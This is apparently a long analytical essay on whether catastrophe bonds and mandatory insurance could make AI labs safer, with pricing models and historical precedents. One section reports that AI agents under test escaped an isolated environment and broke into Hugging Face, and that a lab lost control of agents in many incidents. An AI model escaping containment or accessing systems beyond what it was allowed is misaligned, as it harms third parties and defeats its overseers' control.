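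(1 − p) × (1 − e^(−aR)) = 1 − e^(−ar).

With a riskless return of 1.04 and a equal to 1, a 2% chance of total loss requires R to be about 1.078. Investors want a gain of about 7.8% if nothing goes wrong, which is 3.8 percentage points more than the riskless asset pays. A 5% chance of total loss raises R to about 1.141. If the chance of loss is above 35%, no return is high enough to attract them.

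The table shows what changes the price when the effect is a sum of money and the first bond pays out once harm reaches $300 million.

| Case | Centre μ | Width s | Trigger τ | Chance of loss | Required R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | $77 million | −$300 million | 2% | 1.078 |
| Worse effect expected | −$73 million | $77 million | −$300 million | 5% | 1.141 |
| Less predictable effect | 0 | $102 million | −$300 million | 5% | 1.141 |
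| Trigger harder to meet | 0 | $77 million | −$400 million | 0.6% | 1.050 |

Papyshev and colleagues prove two propositions. First, R falls as μ rises, so a developer pays less if its system is likely to do more good and less harm. Second, R rises with s as long as μ is above τ, so information that makes investors surer of how a system will behave also lowers the price. The exception is a system so harmful that investors expect it to meet the trigger, in which case more certainty raises the price.

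The prices in this example are well below those in AI Frontiers. The margin of 3.8 points over the riskless return is only 1.9 times the expected loss. An investor with a = 2.3 would demand about 10 points, so a strong dislike of the risk could explain the difference. The model probably exaggerates that dislike, because its investor puts everything into one asset, while a real fund could hold an AI bond as a small part of its portfolio.

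Both propositions follow because investors accept a lower return when they think a payout is less likely. They do not show that investors' beliefs would be correct. If a lab persuaded investors that s was $77 million when it was $102 million, they would accept an R of 1.078 while facing a 5% chance of losing everything. They would earn about 2.4% on average, less than the 4% available without risk. Investors would therefore have good reason to check the lab's account, but nobody in the model can pay to learn more, and the developer does not choose how much care to take. Papyshev and colleagues leave the checking to auditors, who do not appear in the equations. They expect auditors to certify good practice, not to predict accidents.

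Another difficulty is that developers who choose their own trigger could cut their costs by making it narrow. Papyshev and colleagues argue that investors would demand a higher return if the trigger were too narrow or too vague. A vague trigger might worry investors, but they should welcome a narrow one because they would rarely have to pay. In the last row of the table, the lab makes its trigger harder to meet and its price falls, although its AI is no safer and its victims are less likely to receive anything. Only the auditors, or a law that set the terms, could prevent this.

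### Trying the triggers on the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models when AI agents running on them escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general says about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected any other models, data or applications that its customers use.

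California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the company had tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

If OpenAI had sold a three-year, $300 million catastrophe bond with an indemnity trigger in January 2026, investors would not have lost anything yet, because no court has ordered OpenAI to pay. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, plus the return of money improperly obtained and any profits from the alleged violations. It also says OpenAI has acknowledged losing control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing. If each incident counted as one violation by each defendant,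 the penalties would come to about $400,000. They would reach $300 million only with 60,000 violations by each, which might be possible if a court counted every user OpenAI had misled.

The bond's terms would also have to settle whether penalties and surrendered profits count as losses, since neither compensates victims for damage. If the case were still in court when the bond expired in January 2029, investors would want their money back and OpenAI would want to keep it in the trust. They might also disagree about what OpenAI knew when it sold the bond. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". If a court agreed, investors could use the ruling to argue that OpenAI had hidden the danger from them.

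A bond with a parametric trigger could have paid out within weeks, but only if the trigger's wording covered the attack. Reti and Weil's example of a trigger is an AI gaining resources above a threshold, which the attack might have met if "resources" included another company's servers. Investors could then have lost $300 million over an incident with little apparent damage. OpenAI would have received far more than it seemed to need, and other labs might conclude that a harmless escape could be profitable. If "resources" meant money or a large amount of computing power, the bond would probably not have paid.

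A bond with an index trigger of $1 billion in industry-wide losses would almost certainly not have paid out. Somebody would also have to decide which losses to count. For storms, firms such as Verisk's PCS collect insurers' figures and estimate the total. A firm doing this for AI would have to separate damage AI caused from damage people did with AI's help.

Reti and Weil suggest combining triggers. A technical failure would move the money into escrow, and no one would receive it until a court confirmed that the lab was liable. In this case, the escape could have frozen the investors' $300 million in July. That would have prevented a needless payout, but investors would now be waiting for the same slow court case as under an indemnity trigger. Even a ruling that OpenAI was a public nuisance might not settle the matter, because it would not necessarily mean that OpenAI owed damages.

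Any trigger based on a lab's own tests also needs a reliable source of evidence. Anyone with the right instruments can measure a storm's air pressure, but the best evidence about an AI agent's behaviour is often in the lab's private records. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21, and OpenAI and two independent firms published technical reports five weeks later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

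A safety index would face the same difficulty. California alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents it acknowledged to investigators. An index that relied on public disclosures would have missed about two-thirds of them. California also says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas largely with public material and redacted documents (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If true, these allegations suggest that an index would need auditors with direct access to a lab's records. A bond contract could require this access as a condition of cover.

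*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) attributes the absence of AI catastrophe bonds to the lack of an accepted parametric trigger. The paper considers a different danger, in which a widely used model fails and many businesses make insurance claims at once. Their insurers would sponsor the bond, which might pay out if an AI provider suffered an outage or withdrew a model. Moral hazard would be low because the insurers do not control the provider. But the insurers could suffer heavy losses without an outage, or few losses from one. Tomei and colleagues illustrate this basis risk with the 2024 CrowdStrike incident, in which a faulty software update disabled computers around the world. The July attack would probably not have met such a trigger, since OpenAI reported no effect on its services.

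Readers of the AI Frontiers article raised harder cases, in which an AI might control money held in a person's name, trick somebody into helping it, or work with AIs from other labs. One reader called the treatment of triggers "hand wavy", and another objected that no courts or industry would be left to settle claims after the worst catastrophes. A precise contract could deal with some of these problems for moderate disasters, but the more exactly it defined the trigger, the more kinds of accident it would probably miss.

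### Investors who bet against AI companies

Many investors like catastrophe bonds because hurricanes and earthquakes have little to do with the stock market. An AI catastrophe, however, would probably lower the share prices of technology companies, so an AI bond would tend to lose its value just when the rest of an investor's portfolio was doing badly. This matters more now that so much of the market depends on AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that leading AI-related companies have produced about three-quarters of the returns on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, since ChatGPT was launched.

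Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. Suppose a fund holds $10 million of an AI bond and expects a disaster to cut the price of these shares by 20%. The fund borrows $50 million of shares and sells them. After a disaster, it could buy them back for $40 million and return them. The $10 million profit would cancel its loss on the bond, leaving it no financial reason to prevent the disaster. If it had borrowed and sold $100 million of shares, it would make $10 million overall from the disaster.

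Such a fund might still want to investigate labs, since early news of a serious weakness would help it bet against their shares. But it could profit by trading on the news without telling the lab. A contract could forbid holders from making these bets, although the ban would be hard to enforce for a bond that changes hands. Holders may therefore have much less interest in safety than the amount of money at risk in the bond suggests.

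### What a bond's price can add to an audit

Some people hope bond prices would pool what many investors know about AI risk. Trout and colleagues doubt this would work well, because labs know much more than everyone else and investors would need a costly assessment before they could set a price. They conclude that bonds cannot replace safety standards, underwriting and audits. They also note that catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market, because full collateral is expensive.

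Weil is one of this paper's listed authors, although being listed does not imply agreement with every claim in it. Trout's employer sells AI insurance and might benefit if labs chose underwriting over bonds, and Reti's start-up might benefit from an AI bond market. Trout and colleagues would still use bonds, alongside an insurer owned by the labs, special liability rules and government cover for the largest losses.

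The two sides agree that audits are necessary, since Reti and Weil would base the surcharge on them. They differ over how much the bond market could add. If every investor relied on the same public index, bond prices would mostly repeat what it already showed. Prices would add new information only if some investors learned things the assessors had missed.

An investor has the strongest reason to look for such things before buying. Suppose a $500,000 investigation might reveal that the expected loss is 4% a year and not 2%. A fund planning to buy $10 million of the bond could then decline and avoid $600,000 of extra expected losses over three years, so it would investigate only if it thought this discovery at least 83% likely. For a fund planning to buy $50 million, the threshold would be only 17%. A few large buyers would therefore examine a lab more closely than many small buyers would.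 If they found a problem, the lab might fix it to win them back, or it might look for less careful buyers.

Reti and Weil argue that even a failed sale would be informative. If nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, that could mean AI catastrophes are more likely than labs and regulators assume. But investors might also stay away because they did not trust the trigger, or because they already owned too many AI shares.

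## The record of catastrophe bonds and their investors

Most catastrophe bonds cover storms and earthquakes, but a few have covered accidents, fraud and hacking. Investors' behaviour in those markets is a rough guide to how they might treat an AI lab.

Before buying, investors look at the modelling firm's estimate of the expected loss and read an offering document that sets out the trigger, the exclusions and the main risks. They also want to know how much of each loss the sponsor will keep, since keeping a share limits moral hazard. After the sale they receive reports of losses that might affect the bond. They can keep or sell it, but they have no vote in the sponsor's business.

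### Whether sponsors become careless

In *Risk transfer and moral hazard*, Götze and Gürtler (2020) tested whether indemnity bonds make US insurers less careful. They combined the insurers' annual financial statements with records of which ones had sponsored bonds.

Nobody can observe an insurer's care directly, so the researchers used its loss adjustment expenses, the money it spends investigating and settling claims, as a proxy. An insurer that spends less on this will probably pay more false or inflated claims. The researchers followed the same insurers over several years in their regressions, which helps separate the effect of a bond from lasting differences between companies. As a check, they matched sponsors with similar insurers that had no bond.

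By this measure, sponsors of indemnity bonds took less care before a disaster but not after one. Götze and Gürtler (2018), in a summary also titled *Risk Transfer and Moral Hazard*, add that sponsors tended to spend more once a trigger event occurred. This may be because investors scrutinize claims when their principal is at risk. The drop in care before a disaster was larger for bonds with higher expected losses. Sponsors that kept a share of the covered losses had more incentive to contain them.

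Spending on claims is a partial measure of care because it misses other ways an insurer can reduce its losses, such as refusing to cover badly built houses or rewarding owners who strengthen their roofs. Spending might also fall because an insurer has become more efficient or faces fewer lawsuits. The results are good evidence that cover weakens one kind of care, but they do not measure how much extra loss investors bore. A lab has far more control over its accidents than an insurer has over hurricanes, so the effect on a lab could be larger.

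Investors do not seem to charge for this carelessness, so a careful sponsor gets little reward. According to Götze and Gürtler, most earlier studies found that the prices of catastrophe bonds do not reflect moral hazard. They suggest that moral hazard is hard to price because it varies with the sponsor's size and market share.

Making the sponsor keep part of the loss would help less with the hypothetical lab. If the lab kept 10% of the $300 million loss, the $2 million precaution would save it only $300,000 a year. The most the lab can lose is the $100 million it owns. Even if it kept that much of the loss, the precaution would save it $1 million a year, the same as if it had no cover. Both savings are below the $2 million cost, so somebody else would still have to press for the precaution.

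### Avalon Re and the oil depots

The closest precedent for a bond on a company's liability is Avalon Re, which raised $405 million in 2005. The sponsor was Oil Casualty Insurance, a Bermuda company that insured oil firms against claims for injuries and property damage. Investors agreed to pay 90% of the insurer's losses above $300 million over three years.

The bond had three classes of $135 million each. The rating agency Fitch explained in Claims Journal that the first two large losses would cost investors nothing, and the third, fourth and fifth would fall on classes C, B and A in turn. Artemis' *Avalon Re Ltd* calls the design risky because two or more major accidents in three years seemed reasonably likely.

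Two covered losses occurred in the first six months. Hurricane Katrina damaged a customer's storage tank and caused an oil spill, and in December 2005 the Buncefield fuel depot in England exploded. By June 2006 Oil Casualty expected to pay at least $140 million for Buncefield. The rating agency Standard & Poor's warned that any further covered loss could fall on class C (Insurance Journal, 2006). In July 2007 a steam pipe exploded in New York.

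The notes were due in June 2008, but nobody yet knew what the claims would cost. The contract let Oil Casualty delay repayment by three months up to eight times, during which investors still received interest. When Oil Casualty extended the notes to June 2009, it estimated the losses at $347 million, according to Artemis' *Avalon Re catastrophe bond maturity extended (again)*. Losses of that size would have cost investors $42.3 million. Claims over a refinery spill and lead paint were also still developing.

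Oil Casualty offered to buy back up to $50 million of the notes for $42.5 million. Artemis' *Oil Casualty Insurance Ltd. completes Avalon Re notes repurchase* reports that the company obtained only $7 million of the notes, all from class B. Investors may have suspected that Oil Casualty, which knew the claims better than they did, made the offer because it expected the notes to recover.

The notes finally matured in June 2010. Standard & Poor's figures, in Insurance Journal (2010), put the losses from Katrina and Buncefield together at $297 million and the steam pipe explosion at $17.1 million:

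$297 million + $17.1 million = $314.1 million

90% × ($314.1 million − $300 million) = $12.69 million.

Class C lost 9.4% of its principal, and the other classes lost none. This result depended on an estimate, because Oil Casualty had reserved the $17.1 million for claims but had not yet paid it. If those claims had come to less than $3 million, investors would have lost nothing.

A bond on a lab's liability could use the same kind of extension to keep the money in trust during a lawsuit. Two extra years might not be enough, though, and investors would probably want a higher coupon for the wait.

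Avalon's investors followed the claims through quarterly loss reports and credit ratings. The reports by Artemis and the rating agencies do not mention anyone asking for safer depots. Such a request would have been difficult to make, since the investors had a contract with Avalon, Avalon had one with Oil Casualty, and only Oil Casualty dealt with the oil companies. Investors in a bond that a lab sponsored itself would be much closer to the company creating the risk.

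### Credit Suisse's operational risk bonds

The Swiss bank Credit Suisse had that closer relationship with investors. From 2016 it used four catastrophe bonds to cover its operational risk, meaning losses from causes such as fraud, unauthorised trading, accounting errors and computer failures. The insurer Zurich insured the bank, and a Bermuda company, Operational Re, raised money from investors to back most of the policy.

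Artemis' *Operational Re Ltd* describes what investors learned about the first bond. They would lose money only if the bank's covered losses passed 3.5 billion Swiss francs in a year, and no single event, however large, could cause that. The bank's risk model put the chance of investors losing everything at about 1 in 1,200 a year. The consultancy Milliman was the modelling agent. A review of the bank's past losses found that investors would have lost nothing between 2001 and 2014.

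That history was weak evidence for such a small probability. Even if the true chance of a loss had been 1 in 20 a year, the chance of no loss in those fourteen years would have been 49%. Investors also had a new reason for doubt. GlobalCapital's *CS turns to bonds to hedge rogue trader risk* reports that the bank was marketing the bond just as it disclosed an unauthorised build-up of positions in its trading business.

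Investors did get better terms from Credit Suisse, which had hoped to sell 630 million francs of notes but sold only 220 million (about $222 million) and raised the coupon on the safer notes from 4% to 4.5%. The riskier notes paid 5.5%, more than 25 times their expected loss. At that rate, an investor would roughly break even if the yearly chance of losing everything were 5%, so the model could have greatly underestimated the risk without making the notes a poor investment. This is close to what Diamond's small lenders do when checking a borrower costs too much.

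Credit Suisse also had far more at stake than the investors, since it would bear the first 3.5 billion francs of losses itself, so they could reasonably hope it would be careful. But in 2021 it lost billions when Archegos, an investment firm that had borrowed heavily from it, collapsed. Funds that the bank managed also faced large losses when the finance company Greensill failed.

A third bond, of $461 million, was outstanding at the time. Investors feared that the two affairs might count as operational losses, and Artemis' *No Archegos or Greensill exposure for Credit Suisse’s operational risk cat bonds* reports that bids for some notes fell as low as 60 cents on the dollar. The fear was unfounded, as covered losses in a year never reached 4% of the level at which the riskiest notes would start to lose money, and the bank repaid investors in full. Some notes still traded at an unusual discount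 in late 2022, evidently because investors could not find out how few of the bank's losses counted.

The lower price did not immediately cost Credit Suisse anything, because the bond's coupons were fixed. It might have mattered when the bank sold its fourth bond, of $217 million, in January 2023, but the policy behind that bond excluded any event the bank had already discovered and any new event with the same cause. Its buyers therefore had no financial reason to ask whether the bank had fixed the weaknesses behind the Archegos affair.

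Two months later a crisis of confidence forced Credit Suisse to sell itself to its rival UBS. The bonds did not pay out. They required more than one qualifying event, and Artemis' *Credit Suisse operational risk cat bonds said unaffected by sale to UBS* says that a loss of confidence probably did not qualify. UBS did not take over the insurance policy, and investors got their money back at the end of the bonds' first year.

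Artemis covered all four bonds and describes investors bargaining over size and price, but it does not mention them asking the bank to change how it supervised its traders. They might have asked privately. Still, safety was not the main selling point for either side. A Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal says the prospectus presented the bonds as good for both parties because investors received coupons and the bank could hold less capital under banking rules.

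A lab could fail in a similar way. If its models behaved so dangerously that customers stopped trusting it, but caused none of the losses listed in the contract, the lab could collapse while investors kept all their principal.

### Cyber catastrophe bonds

Cyber bonds show how investors come to accept an unfamiliar risk. Insurers sponsor them to cover very large claims from hacking and computer failures. The first ones that large investors could easily resell to one another appeared in late 2023. Sponsors had sold $1.235 billion of these by the end of 2025, up from $785 million a year earlier, according to figures from the rating agency AM Best in Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced*.

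The first $415 million of cyber catastrophe bonds had two-year terms, so only about $820 million would have remained outstanding in early 2026, little more than 1% of the catastrophe bond market. Sponsors sold no more in the first eight months of that year. In November, the insurer Beazley began marketing its next cyber bond, with a target of at least $200 million (Evans, *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond*, 2026).

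The table applies AM Best's multiples to a $300 million bond with an expected loss of 2%.

| Bond | Coupon divided by expected loss | Sponsor's yearly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Beazley, 2024 | 10.5 to 11.3 | $63 million to $68 million |
| Beazley, latest completed bond | 5.1 to 8.5 | $31 million to $51 million |
| Chubb, first bond | 6.7 | $40 million |
| Chubb, second bond | 5.4 | $32 million |
| Average property bond, 2025 | 2.97 | $18 million |

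AM Best offers two explanations for the fall. Investors may have become less wary of a new risk, or they may have responded to the sponsors' efforts to inform them. Beazley and Chubb had been open about the policies they sold and how they modelled and priced the risk. Storm bonds had also become cheaper since 2023, so some of the fall probably had nothing to do with cyber risk.

Openness could be valuable to a lab even if it had only a small effect. The drop from 10.5 to 5.1 would save the sponsor in the table about $32 million a year. If openness accounted for a fifth of that, a lab could gain more than $6 million a year by letting investors see more of its work, though the lab would choose what to share.

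It is also unclear whether investors would ask about safety practices. *Catalysing Cyber Risk Transfer to Capital Markets* (Pain 2024) draws on interviews with sponsors, investors and intermediaries about the early deals. Investors mostly wanted cover that would pay out only after rare, extreme events. They worried that policies defined a cyber event in different ways, that the bonds were hard to resell, and that a major attack would also hurt their other investments. Pain does not list poor security at the insured companies among the main obstacles. There are too many of those companies for a bond investor to inspect each one, a problem that would not arise with a single lab.

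Because the bonds cover only extreme events, investors have little reason to care about smaller failures. A Microsoft 365 outage in 2026 may have cost insurers between $100 million and $1 billion, but the investment firm Euler ILS expected this to fall well short of the level at which cyber bonds lose money (Willard, *Microsoft 365 outage losses expected well-below cyber cat bond attachments*, 2026). Similarly, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, alarmed the cyber industry, the fund manager Man Group argued that the structure of existing bonds would protect investors (Willard, *Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence*, 2026). Man Group may well be right, but such protection also gives investors a reason not to investigate the model.

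Most cyber bonds have indemnity triggers, but in April 2024 the reinsurer Hannover Re sponsored a small parametric one. The trigger for the $13.75 million bond depends on how long a major US cloud provider's service is down.

### What bank bondholders achieve

Catastrophe bonds are too few and too rarely triggered to test statistically whether investors change sponsors' conduct, but bank debt allows such a test. Investors who buy a bank's bonds lose money if it fails and gain little if its risks pay off, so they should prefer it to be cautious. Banks also borrow often, which gives these investors more frequent chances to demand higher interest or refuse to lend.

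Bliss and Flannery (2002), in *Market Discipline in the Governance of U.S. Bank Holding Companies*, distinguish between investors monitoring a bank and influencing it. Investors monitor a bank if they understand changes in its condition and those changes are reflected in its share and bond prices. They influence it if the resulting price changes lead managers to act. Earlier research had found plenty of evidence of monitoring, but little evidence on influence outside rare events such as the dismissal of managers.

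Bliss and Flannery (2001), in an earlier version of the paper, describe the test in detail. It covers 107 US bank holding companies between 1986 and 1997 and 18 measures of what managers did, such as issuing shares, raising dividends or adding staff. Let R be the size of a recent fall in the price of a bank's shares or bonds, A what managers did next, and X other conditions, such as bad loans. In simplified form, the first equation is

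A = a0 + a1 × R + a2 × X + e.

If a1 is not zero, managers behave differently after a price fall. The term e is the part of their action that the equation does not predict. The second equation tests whether investors liked that surprise, where P is the change in price in the same quarter and u is everything left over:

P = b0 + b1 × e + b2 × X + u.

Influence requires both a1 and b1 to be nonzero. It benefits investors if the two have the same sign, because managers then respond to a fall in price by doing more of what raises it or less of what lowers it.

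Past prices helped to predict 12 of the 18 measures, so managers may have been paying attention to them. But share prices responded clearly to surprise changes in only three or four measures, depending on the version of the test, and bond prices responded weakly to one. Where prices both predicted a measure and responded to surprises in it, managers more often went against investors' wishes than followed them. For example, banks became less likely to raise their dividends after their share prices fell, although shareholders welcomed surprise increases.

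Bliss and Flannery also tried a looser test that considers only the signs of the numbers. Across 36 comparisons, they found eight clear cases of beneficial influence by shareholders and four of the opposite. For bondholders they found eight and seven, about what one would expect if bondholders had no consistent influence.

These results are weaker evidence against investor influence than they may appear. The test cannot detect influence when a manager avoids a reckless loan for fear of upsetting bondholders. Government supervisors may also have given investors less reason to act. And the test measures whether managers please investors, not whether they make the bank safer. For example, keeping dividends low after a bad quarter disappoints shareholders but leaves the bank with more money to absorb losses.

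Bliss and Flannery conclude that investors' everyday influence on banks is "more a matter of faith than of empirical evidence", and in the 2001 version of their paper they warn supervisors not to rely on investors to restrain banks. Later research, including *Do Stock Markets Discipline US Bank Holding Companies* (Baele, De Bruyckere and colleagues, 2014), examines the same question for shareholders. However, shareholders' appetite for risk makes them a poor model for catastrophe bond investors.

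Lenders can force a company to change when it needs their money immediately. Bliss and Flannery give the example of the US railway company Penn Central, which had to file for bankruptcy after investors refused to renew its short-term loans. A lab would face similar pressure only when it needed to sell a new bond.

Besides its catastrophe bonds, Credit Suisse had sold about $17 billion of debt that regulators could cancel in a crisis, and they cancelled all of it when the bank failed in March 2023. The holders of this debt had almost 80 times as much at stake as the investors in the last catastrophe bond, but that did not prevent the failure. Swissinfo reports that investors still rushed to buy new debt of the same kind when UBS offered it later that year.

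## Statistical studies of laws that required a bond or private insurance

A surety examines its customer each time the customer needs a bond, while a bond investor may deal with a sponsor once every three years. Where the law requires a bond, a firm that no surety will back may have to close. Some US states have introduced laws requiring firms to have bonds or private insurance, so economists can compare accidents with and without these requirements.

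### How a surety chooses its customers

Construction is the clearest example, because US law requires bonds on federal building contracts worth $150,000 or more. NASBP's *Answers to 32 Questions Public and Private Owners Ask About Contract Bonding* (2024), a guide from a trade association for firms that sell bonds, lists what a contractor will probably have to supply, including three years of accounts, loan agreements, a report on unfinished jobs, the CVs of key staff and copies of the contracts it hopes to win. IRMI's *Surety bonds explained* groups a surety's checks under character, capacity and capital.

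The surety examines the contractor's skill as well as its finances because it might have to pay someone else to finish the job. A bank that issues a letter of credit, another kind of guarantee, checks only whether the contractor could repay the bank. The two usual construction bonds together cost between 0.5% and 3% of the contract price, or up to $300,000 on a $10 million contract. NASBP's *Intro to contract surety bonding* (2024) describes the premium as partly a fee for the surety's examination of the contractor.

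Because sureties aim to lose nothing, they also help contractors with financing, engineering and operations, according to NASBP. But Shahinian and Kantar explain that the party the bond protects usually chooses its wording, and the surety must accept that wording or decline to issue the bond.

If accidents fall after a government requires bonds or insurance, the reason may be that sureties and insurers turned away the weakest firms (screening), charged careful firms less (pricing), or visited firms and made them fix faults (inspection). A surety can screen and price largely from documents the firm provides. Of the three, inspection matters most for AI labs, because their application forms might reveal little about how dangerous their models are.

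### Oil and gas drillers in Texas

A driller that goes bankrupt may leave unplugged wells, which can leak methane and contaminate groundwater. In June 2001 Texas passed a law requiring all its oil and gas producers to post a bond. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) used the change to measure how much damage drillers had been doing because bankruptcy protected them from paying for it.

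The bond requirement took effect over twelve months from March 2002, as each firm's annual licence came up for renewal. The regulator had assigned the renewal months, so firms could not delay the bond by choosing a later one. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* bases its estimates on about 6,300 to 8,900 firms, depending on the period. The share of firms leaving the industry rose by 5 to 7 percentage points, from about 10% a year.

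Nearly all the additional firms that left were small. Among the smallest fifth of drillers, 28% left in the year the law took effect, up from 16.5% the year before. About 7% of the largest fifth left in each of those years. Small firms also sold some of their better sites, and most of the production they gave up moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

The number of abandoned wells per site fell by 65%, and violations of water protection rules fell by 25%. Blowouts, in which a driller loses control of a well, fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), a summary of the research, notes that violations fell among small drillers but did not change meaningfully among large ones.

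The main threat to these results is that something else may have changed in Texas at the same time. The figures for violations and blowouts compare the years before and after June 2001, when the law passed, although no firm had to comply until nine months later. Boomhower checked the regulator's other new rules from that period and found them mostly procedural. A comparison with neighbouring Louisiana still showed blowouts falling by 51%. However, many blowout records do not clearly identify the driller, so it is hard to tell how much of that fall came from the small firms most affected by the law.

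Screening explains much of the improvement. Insurers set premiums by a driller's finances and safety record, and the American Economic Association reports that the drillers with the worst environmental records left the market. Pricing by safety record would also have given the remaining firms a reason to be careful. Firms that left after the requirement was fully in force abandoned about 0.025 wells per site, compared with 0.08 before. They may have cleaned up to avoid owing money to a surety, or the least responsible firms may have already left. These figures don't record whether sureties visited any wells.

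### Fuel tanks in Michigan

Federal rules issued in 1988 required owners of underground fuel tanks, mostly petrol stations, to have at least $1 million of cover for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds, financed mostly by petrol taxes, that provided this cover for a flat fee, typically $100 per tank a year. Michigan's fund ran out of money, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance. Illinois's fund also became insolvent, but the state kept the fund going by raising its petrol tax.

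*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) used records of about 236,000 tanks to compare leaks in the three states from 1990 to 2003.

| State | Cover after mid-1995 | Yearly leaks per 100 facilities, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 facilities, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private insurance | 6.51 | 2.56 | 60.6% |
| Illinois | State fund | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46.2% |
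| Indiana | State fund | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49.0% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal technical standards were phasing out old steel tanks. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 facilities than Illinois's. Yin and colleagues estimate that this larger drop meant about 3,200 fewer leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in clean-up costs.

That estimate may be too high, because Michigan started with more leaks and older tanks and so had more room to improve. If its rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached 3.50 per 100 facilities. The actual rate was 0.94 lower, which implies about 2,000 prevented leaks. The federal standards may also have helped Michigan more because its tanks were worse. The published margins of error allow for mistakes in recording leaks but not for other events that affected only one state.

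Owners with private insurance might also have concealed leaks to avoid higher premiums. Yin and colleagues think this unlikely because the fine was $11,000 a day and a later buyer of the site would normally test the soil. They still call for researchers to repeat the study in the nine other states that had closed their funds.

There is strong evidence that insurers' pricing contributed to Michigan's improvement. One large insurer charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and up to $1,850 for an old single-walled one. The owner of three 25-year-old single-walled tanks could save about $3,300 in a year by replacing them, but would have saved nothing under the state fund. Stations that stayed open throughout the study accounted for about half of the amount by which Michigan's improvement exceeded Illinois's. These Michigan stations also cut their number of tanks by 16%, while similar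 stations in Illinois and Indiana hardly changed theirs.

The other half came from stations that eventually closed. Michigan did not lose a larger share of its stations than Illinois, but the ones it lost had been more prone to leaks. High premiums probably caused some of these closures, and others may have happened because insurers refused to cover the stations. In 1997, one insurer declined to cover a typical tank system from 1975.

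Insurers did not need to inspect much to achieve this. A tank's age and material predict leaks well, and an owner can state both on a form. Insurers gave owners incentives to use particular maintenance firms, to reduce moral hazard, but state employees did the routine inspections, checking 30% to 40% of Michigan's tanks each year. An AI lab's insurer would have no facts as simple as a tank's age and material to use in setting a price.

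In Michigan, private insurance worked better than a subsidised fund that charged every owner the same, but this does not show that insurance is better than having no cover. AI labs have no such fund, so for them insurance should be compared with liability alone. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) argues that insurance can work where fines do not, because small firms can escape a fine through bankruptcy, but this argument is weaker for a lab rich enough to pay.

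### Defendants on bail

Commercial bail in the United States is a type of surety bond. A bond dealer guarantees that a defendant will appear in court. If the defendant disappears, the dealer forfeits the bond, usually after a grace period of 90 to 180 days. The defendant pays a nonrefundable fee, and critics, including judges, have argued that this leaves defendants with no financial reason to turn up.

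In *The Fugitive*, Helland and Tabarrok (2004) compared rates of missed court dates among about 36,800 people released before trial on felony charges in large US counties between 1988 and 1996. Of those released on their own recognisance, meaning on a promise to return, 26% missed a court date, compared with 17% of those who used a bond dealer.

Judges do not assign bail at random, so defendants with a bond dealer might have differed from other released defendants from the start. Helland and Tabarrok used each defendant's charge, criminal record, age, sex and county to estimate how likely each type of release was, and compared people with similar estimates. Defendants with a bond dealer were still 7.3 percentage points less likely to miss court, a reduction of 28%. Among defendants who missed court, those with a bond dealer were 53% less likely to remain at large for a year or more.

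Bail bond dealers protect themselves in much the same way as other sureties. They ask for collateral and for relatives to co-sign, so a defendant's mother may lose her house if he flees. Some require regular check-ins, and many remind defendants of their court dates. If a defendant disappears, the dealer can send a bounty hunter, who may break into the defendant's home without a warrant.

Defendants who paid the full bail in cash had their own money at stake but no dealer watching them, and they missed court about as often as similar defendants who used a dealer. Among defendants who missed court, however, using a dealer was associated with a 64% lower chance of remaining a fugitive. The dealers' check-ins and reminders therefore seem to have prevented no more missed court dates than a cash deposit would have, while their pursuit of people who ran made a large difference.

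Bail bond dealers can refuse risky customers, possibly for reasons that do not appear in court records. To check whether this affected their results, Helland and Tabarrok compared how often defendants were arrested for another crime before trial, assuming that the type of release does not affect this. Rates were almost the same for similar defendants released through a dealer and on their own recognisance, which suggests that dealers had not simply picked safer customers. Defendants released through a dealer were 4.5 percentage points more likely to be rearrested than those who paid cash bail. They may therefore have been a riskier group, in which case dealers did more to get people to court than the comparison with cash bail suggests.

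The Prison Policy Initiative argues in *All profit, no risk*, a report critical of the industry, that bail companies and their insurers almost always avoid paying when a client disappears, and that police do much of the work of finding fugitives. If so, bail companies have less at stake than the size of their bonds suggests. But for police work to explain any higher capture rate among these companies' clients, police would have to work harder to find them than to find people who paid cash, and there is no obvious reason why they would.

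Of the three studies, this one provides the best evidence that a surety's own monitoring can change outcomes. But most of the benefit came after the defendant had broken the agreement. Late enforcement still helps with bail because a fugitive who returns can stand trial, but a lab's surety could not undo an attack on the power grid by finding whoever was responsible.

### Bonds that were too small or backed by nobody else

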